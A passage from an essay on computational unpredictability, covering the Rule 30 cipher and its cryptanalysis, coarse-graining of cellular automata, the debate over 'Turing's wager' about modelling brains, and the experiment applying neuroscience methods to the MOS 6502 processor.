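Rivest and colleagues considered a simpler puzzle, in which the solver tries every possible key to a cipher. They rejected it because many computers can share the search, so a thousand finish about a thousand times sooner. Computers cannot share a chain of squarings, because each squaring starts from the previous result. Turing's observer could divide the possible programs among many computers, though there would still be far too many to test. Adding computers does almost nothing to speed up an intrinsically sequential process, so someone waiting for it to finish needs a faster computer.

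### Rule 30 as a cipher

A cipher based on Rule 30 has provided a fairly direct test of whether a rule that seems irreducible can protect a secret. Wolfram proposed it in 1985 and described it in *Cryptography with Cellular Automata* (Wolfram, 1986). The cells form a ring, and the starting row is the secret key. The sender watches one cell and adds its successive values, without carrying, to the digits of the message. Wolfram wrote that no known systematic method could recover the starting row in less than exponential time.

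An observer who has a message and its enciphered form can add them to get the values of the watched cell. The rule is public, so the observer lacks only the starting row. Wolfram's observer therefore has less to discover than Turing's, who must also find the rule.

In *Rule 30 cryptography*, Wolfram recalls that Richard and Carl Feynman were among those who tried to break the cipher and failed. Willi Meier and Othmar Staffelbach succeeded in 1991. Their paper, *Analysis of Pseudo Random Sequences Generated by Cellular Automata*, includes an example with five cells, called A to E here. The cells form a ring, so E is the left neighbour of A.

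| Step | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The attacker knows only column A, which is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Under Rule 30, a cell's next value is its left neighbour's current value, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1. The rule also works sideways, as in Jen's proof. A cell's left neighbour has the cell's next value, reversed under the same condition. Wolfram knew this when he proposed the cipher. However, working sideways requires two neighbouring columns, and the attacker has only one.

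1. The attacker guesses the starting values of B, C, D and E at random.
2. The attacker runs the rule forward from the guess, using the known values of A, to get a possible column B. If the guess for B was 1, the column is 1, 1, 1, 0 whatever the guesses for C, D and E were.
3. Working sideways from columns A and B, the attacker finds that E, D, C and B started as 1, 1, 0 and 1.
4. The attacker runs the ring from this starting row, 01011, and checks that it produces column A.

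The attack has an even chance of succeeding on the first trial, although only one of the sixteen possible guesses is completely right. Larger rings have the same weakness, because a change to a cell spreads left at only about a quarter of a cell per step. Most wrong guesses for distant cells therefore do not affect column B in time to matter. In tests with 17 cells, Meier and Staffelbach found an average of only 42 possible columns next to the known one, out of 131,072 sequences of that length.

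They then attacked 100 random keys for each ring size. The table gives the average number of trials for the easier half of the keys.

| Cells in the ring | Possible keys | Average trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 24 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 334 |
| 150 | 1.4 × 10^45 | 2,740 |
| 200 | 1.6 × 10^60 | 23,368 |

Wolfram had suggested a ring of 127 cells. Breaking rings of 120 and 130 cells took fewer than 1,700 trials each on average, again for the easier half of the keys. For 200 cells, each trial involves roughly 80,000 cell updates, so the whole attack takes about two billion updates, or two seconds on a processor that does a billion a second. Meier and Staffelbach concluded that a secure ring would need about 1,000 cells.

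Each trial in the attack updates the cells one at a time, with no shortcut for running Rule 30, and after finding the key the attacker still has to run the ring to predict its later output. So Rule 30 may be as irreducible as Wolfram believes, even though the cipher was far weaker than one would expect from the number of keys. The cipher's apparent randomness did not protect it either, although Wolfram had found no statistical regularities in sequences shorter than the ring's cycle.

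Hidden states can still be hard to recover despite this result, because the number of trials grows quickly and the attack depends on seeing the cell at every step. Wolfram says his early calculations already suggested that a strong cipher should not use every value in a column. In *A New Kind of Science*, he still strongly suspected that simple rules could provide ciphers at least as secure as any known. He may be right, but skipping values helps by giving the attacker less information, not by making the rule harder to run.

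### Where the two difficulties meet

The two kinds of difficulty are still somewhat connected. A process with a simple formula often has a pattern that an outsider can notice. The centre column of Rule 158, for example, repeats 1, 1, 1, 0, so anyone could predict it after seeing a dozen values, without knowing the rule. In his chapter on perception and analysis, Wolfram says that most sequences generated by Rule 30 look completely random to every method he has discussed up to that point. Irreducibility thus removes one easy way of predicting a machine from outside. But AES applied to 1, 2, 3 and so on also shows no known pattern, even though its owner has a shortcut.

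Irreducibility also makes guesses about a program slow to test. Wolfram observes that trying every possible key always works in principle but becomes infeasible as the number of cells grows. An observer who tests candidate programs has to run each one, and if none has a shortcut, every test takes the full time. If a program ran for a century before replying, testing even one wrong guess could take that long.

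Irreducibility makes almost no difference for Turing's program. The smaller estimate of the program's size allows about 10^301 candidates. Testing each on one number takes up to 1,100 instructions, so the whole search could take about 10^304. If a shortcut gave each candidate's reply in a single instruction, the search would still take 10^301 instructions. The observer needs a way to reject huge numbers of candidates at once, as Meier and Staffelbach did when one trial covered many possible starting rows.

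A defender of the connection could reply that this search is itself a computation, and that Turing's claim amounts to calling it irreducible. This is close to the truth, but it applies the term to a different process. The search takes a list of replies and produces a program, while the program takes a number and produces a reply. The program may run quickly even when the search is infeasible, which is what cryptographers want from a one-way function. Wolfram's arguments about Rule 30 concern the work of running the rule forward, so they do not establish that the search is hard.

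Wolfram apparently did not use irreducibility to explain Turing's challenge in his treatment of ciphers. His notes on the subject, *Cryptography and Cryptanalysis* (Wolfram), have nineteen headings, and none refers to the challenge. He may discuss it elsewhere.

### Predicting less than everything

Both kinds of unpredictability may matter less to someone who does not need every detail. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested this idea on the 256 simplest cellular automata, using a method called coarse-graining. They combined several neighbouring cells into one larger cell and the same number of steps into one longer step. They then looked for a simpler description of the larger cells that followed its own rule. They required this rule to predict the larger cells exactly, whatever the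 starting row.

Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. A cell becomes 1 only if it and its two neighbours read 111, 100 or 001. An observer could group the cells in threes and record only whether all three are 1.

1. Three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row, because no other five cells give three 1s under the rule.
2. In the same way, those five come only from seven, and those seven from nine.
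3. So a group is all 1s after three steps only if it and the groups on either side were all 1s at the start.

In Rule 128, a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1, so there is an obvious formula for its later states. To predict whether three particular adjacent cells will all be 1 after three million steps, one only has to check whether the 6,000,003 cells centred on them in the starting row are all 1. The prediction is reliable, but for a random starting row the answer is almost always no.

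Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules, but this does not make all 240 easy to predict. Rule 105, for instance, becomes Rule 150, which is about as complex. Rule 110 becomes Rule 0, where every cell turns white after one step. We can predict from this only that the pattern 01010 never appears in a particular group of five cells after the start. They call Rule 110 irreducible because it is universal. Universality does not imply irreducibility, but their example does show that a universal system can have some predictable features.

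Rule 30 is one of the sixteen rules for which no coarse-graining had been found. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) searched for coarse-grainings from one of the 256 rules to another, using groups of up to seven cells. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 ways to assign a 0 or a 1 to every possible group of seven, so their method discards many at a time. They found 56 new coarse-grainings but none for those sixteen rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld argue in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* that the chance of finding a coarse-graining approaches certainty as the groups get larger. Rule 30 may therefore have one that nobody has found, but it could be as uninformative as Rule 110's.

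Turing also accepted less than exact prediction when he argued that a digital computer could imitate a continuous machine. His example was a differential analyser, which calculates with continuously moving parts. He suggested that the computer, when asked for the value of π, could answer 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 or 3.16 with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06 respectively. If the analyser's answers followed the same probabilities, the two machines would agree only about 37% of the time, but their disagreements would not reveal which was the computer.

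Coarse-graining and Turing's imitation relax the standard in different ways. Israeli and Goldenfeld's rules are always right, but only about selected features. Turing's computer gives a complete answer that often differs from the analyser's. Neither approach would help meet Turing's challenge. If an observer could reliably predict some feature of the replies, such as their first digit, the program would fail the test that Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali devised.

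Imitating the Manchester program, on the other hand, might be very easy. Suppose the program is memoryless. An imitator who knew nothing about it could answer each new number with a random sixteen-figure number, and keep a list so as to repeat the answer if the same number came up again. If Turing was right about how little the replies reveal, nobody without the program could tell the imitator from the machine. But the imitator would have only one chance in 10^16 of giving the machine's actual reply to a new number.

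## Whether the claim extends to brains

Turing used the Manchester program to make a modest point about people, that failing to find laws behind their behaviour does not show that there are none. Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues (2017) drew a much bolder conclusion from the same program in *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager*. They say Turing bet that an investigator would need at least a thousand years to work out the program's calculations. They argue that a complete mathematical description of the brain must take even longer, because the brain takes in signals from tens of thousands of sensory receptors and its calculations are far more complicated than anything a single programmer could write.

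### The case for the wager

Thwaites and colleagues admit that two developments have made the task easier than it was in 1950. Neuroscientists can now take measurements inside the brain, such as blood oxygen levels or the rate at which nerve cells fire. Similarly, measuring the charge on parts of the Manchester computer while it ran would have left fewer equations to consider. Computers can also now test thousands of candidate equations a second.

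They doubt that this helps enough. Someone has to think of the candidates first, and few people have proposed equations for tasks such as recognising a face or understanding language. Three of the most requested search terms in the Kymata Atlas, a Cambridge database of equations for brain processes, are "morality", "consciousness" and "ego". But their main reason is that there are so many possibilities. To find the Manchester program, an investigator might have to test more equations than there are atoms in the observable universe, and just part of a brain would require testing even more.

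They don't want modellers to give up, because they think the task is slow rather than impossible. They recommend using supercomputers, modelling processes that matter for a particular technology or illness, and looking for basic principles of the cortex that would rule out many equations at once. The European Human Brain Project, which received €1 billion in 2013 to model the whole brain, had to scale back its ambitions after widespread criticism from scientists. Their advice is sensible, and people could accept it without accepting the wager.

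### What Turing wrote, and what follows from it

Copeland and Proudfoot reply that the argument appears nowhere in Turing's writings. Thwaites and colleagues end by quoting his remark that we know of no circumstances in which we could say "We have searched enough", and they apply it to an endless search for the mathematics of the mind. But they leave out the sentence that comes next, "There are no such laws." Turing was warning against concluding that no such laws exist, and he did not estimate how long it would take to find them.

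His letters do not support the wager either. Soon after the war he told the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby that he was more interested in producing models of the brain's action than in practical computing. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) prints a letter he wrote to the computer scientist Beatrice Worsley in about June 1951. In it Turing says that if random processes can describe what we know about a neuron, a larger and faster version of the Manchester computer could in principle calculate samples of the behaviour of any mechanism made of neurons. He adds that this would probably take immensely more storage, or that people might have the storage and "just won't find an appropriate programme". This comes closest to the wager's pessimism, but Turing says only "perhaps", and he does not mention the unpredictable program there.

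Copeland and Proudfoot's second reply is that the argument is invalid. They set it out like this:

1. It would take at least a thousand years to determine the calculations in Turing's program.
2. The calculations in the brain are far more complicated.
3. So it would take well over a thousand years to determine the calculations in the brain.

They accept both premises for the sake of argument. But if Turing's program imitated a cipher machine, he designed it to resist analysis. A more complicated system that nobody designed that way could be easier to work out. Moore's combination lock, for example, has far fewer states than Rivest and Schapire's ring of digits but takes far longer to identify. The first premise is also doubtful, since a few minutes of questioning would be enough to predict the output of the ten-wheel cipher that Copeland and Proudfoot suggest.

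The comparison with atoms is less impressive than it sounds. Possible programs of just 267 binary digits, or about thirteen instructions on the Manchester computer, outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. Nearly every program worth studying is longer than that, including many that are easy to predict.

The wager also assumes that the brain carries out a definite set of calculations, as a program does. Turing denied that the nervous system is a discrete-state machine, and *Alan Turing and Neural Computation* argues that it may not be an analog computer either, because firing rates vary smoothly but consist of separate spikes. The neuroscientist Romain Brette goes further in his 2026 book *The Brain, In Theory*. According to 王's (2026) review, *大脑是不是一台计算机？* ("Is the brain a computer?"), Brette denies that anyone or anything programmed the brain. The strengths of its connections keep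 changing by themselves, so they are not settings that somebody fixed in advance. If Brette is right, there may be no finished list of equations to find. But this would hardly make brains easier to predict, so it is more an objection to how the wager is worded than to its pessimism.

### A weaker version

A defender could claim only that, since a small program is so hard to predict, learning to predict the brain will probably take a very long time. The program is weak evidence even for this, because Turing chose it for being hard to predict. He could have found such a program even if hardly any others were like it.

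A counting argument works better and doesn't need the Manchester program. The brain has more than a hundred trillion connections, according to 王. Suppose the strength of each takes just one binary digit to record, and nobody can work out any of these digits from the others. An outsider learns about them only from replies, and a reply of sixteen decimal digits carries at most about 53 binary digits of information. At one reply every two seconds, receiving a hundred trillion binary digits would take about 120,000 years, and cleverer analysis could not shorten this.

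This supports only a narrow version of the wager, about obtaining a complete description of one person's brain from typed replies alone. Predicting roughly what somebody will say takes far less information, and many of the brain's connections may not affect the prediction. The brain would also have changed long before the observer finished. Above all, the figure depends on how quickly the observer can get information, and instruments inside a system can provide it much faster than a keyboard.

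### Measuring from the inside

Internal measurements can make a program much easier to identify by letting an observer test its steps separately. Suppose a program has ten steps, each of which is one of a thousand known operations. An observer who sees only the input and the final reply may have to consider 1,000^10, or 10^30, combinations. If the observer also sees the number produced by each step, they can test each step separately, trying at most 10 × 1,000, or 10,000, operations on each example. Even a single measurement halfway through reduces the problem to two searches of 10^15 combinations each.

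Ciphers also lose most of their protection if someone can read their intermediate results. AES-128 begins by adding its secret key to the input without carrying, so anyone who could read the sum could recover the key by adding the input again. The Manchester computer's program would have been even easier to read, because the electronic store held each binary digit as a dot of light on a cathode-ray tube, small for 1 and large for 0.

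Even if Turing's claim about a sealed machine is true, it is a poor guide to what neuroscientists can achieve, because that depends on what they can measure and whether they can make sense of it.

### The microprocessor experiment

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested what neuroscientists' methods would reveal given nearly perfect measurements. They applied the methods to the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. They took the idea from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in 2002 whether a biologist could fix a radio. In Brown's (2014) retelling, in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, an engineer would trace the circuit, while a biologist would get a hundred radios, remove one transistor from each and listen for odd noises.

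Another group, the Visual6502 team, had already dissolved the casing of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon and reconstructed the wiring of the processor's 3,510 switching transistors. A simulation based on that wiring gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. At that rate, it would produce a hundred trillion bits in under two and a half hours.

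Jonas and Kording simulated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, for ten seconds each. Nobody played them, because the simulation was too slow and had no controls. The researchers then disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
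| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(These published figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Each transistor does a simple job, such as helping to add two binary digits, and a game presumably fails without it if the game happens to need that job when it starts. Jonas and Kording therefore call it grossly misleading to conclude, by the usual reasoning about brain damage, that some of the 186 might be "Donkey Kong transistors".

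They also analysed the transistors' activity, treating each switch from off to on as a nerve cell firing. One method, Granger causality, tests whether the past activity of one region improves predictions of another region's activity. The table also includes an analysis of part of the wiring.

| Analysis | What it recovered | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Groups that store digits, invert signals or control registers | How the groups work together |
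| Matching each transistor's activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong matches for a few transistors | The five it picked out as examples do not directly control brightness |
| Correlations among 64 transistors | Weak links between pairs, strong ones overall | The simple way in which transistors interact |
| Average activity in each region | Rhythms that look like those of real brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
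| Granger causality | Registers affect the accumulator, which holds results | In *Pitfall*, that the accumulator also affects the registers |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | The clock, and the signal for reading or writing memory | What the processor does with the data |

Jonas and Kording could judge these results because they knew what a good explanation of the processor looks like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out using its registers and arithmetic unit, and then fetches the next. The arithmetic unit contains adders built from logic gates, which are made of transistors. Computer science students routinely learn this explanation, but none of the analyses produced it.

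### Why complete data were not enough

The choice of behaviour was part of the problem, because starting a game uses many functions at once, and starting three games leaves much of what the chip can do untested. If the chip had performed the same addition repeatedly, disabling transistors might have revealed the adder. Jonas and Kording suggest controlling exactly which instructions are running. They also say a better theory would have helped, because someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. They would also like methods that search for a hierarchy of parts or compare several processors.

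Jonas and Kording could in principle have written simple test programs for the chip, but they lacked a comparable way to control living brains. Their result therefore counts against a particular set of methods, used much as neuroscientists use them, and not against everything one could do with complete access. They acknowledge that brains differ from processors in many ways, but most of the differences they list should make the chip easier to understand. It is small and predictable, and has only one type of transistor, so if a method fails on it, that failure should be explained before anyone trusts the method on a brain.

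In a more recent and more encouraging test, *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) uses a simulated zebrafish whose circuits are completely known. Given information about which neurons were connected, a search method correctly identified whether the connections were positive or negative and closely matched their strengths. That information was a large hint, however, and even a correct list of connection strengths may not explain what the circuit is doing.

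### Prediction without understanding

Anyone who has the 6502's wiring diagram and a game's program can run the simulation to predict what every transistor in it will do, without knowing what a register is. Turing would have counted this as successful prediction. Jonas and Kording could already predict the chip this way, since they had the program, the wiring and every internal state, but they were looking for an explanation.

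People can also understand a system without being able to predict it, as the designers of AES do when they don't have the key.

*From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) discusses the same distinction in recent brain research. One neural network it describes predicts activity in the visual cortex of mice, even for animals and kinds of image that were new to the network. Another, Centaur, predicts people's choices in psychology experiments better than older models of cognition do. Yet Centaur sometimes predicts accurately even without information about the task, by using patterns in people's earlier choices, which is not how the participants were making their decisions.

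Serre and Pavlick compare such models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of planets accurately from a false theory of how they move. They also cite networks trained on simulated orbits that obeyed Newton's laws. The networks predicted the orbits well but failed at related physics problems, so they had apparently not learned the laws.

A false theory that predicted correctly would meet Turing's challenge, but the orbit example suggests why scientists usually want more. A model that has learned only the regularities in its training data may fail when conditions change. A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know how the patient's brain will respond to a change that nobody has yet made to it.

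Serre and Pavlick also consider a "digital twin", a model whose output nobody could distinguish from recordings of a particular person's brain. They point out that building one would still only be a success at prediction, and might replace one black box with another. The model would at least be easier to study, since researchers could record all its internal states and repeat any experiment. But Jonas and Kording had those advantages with the microprocessor, and they still needed better experiments and some idea of what to look for.
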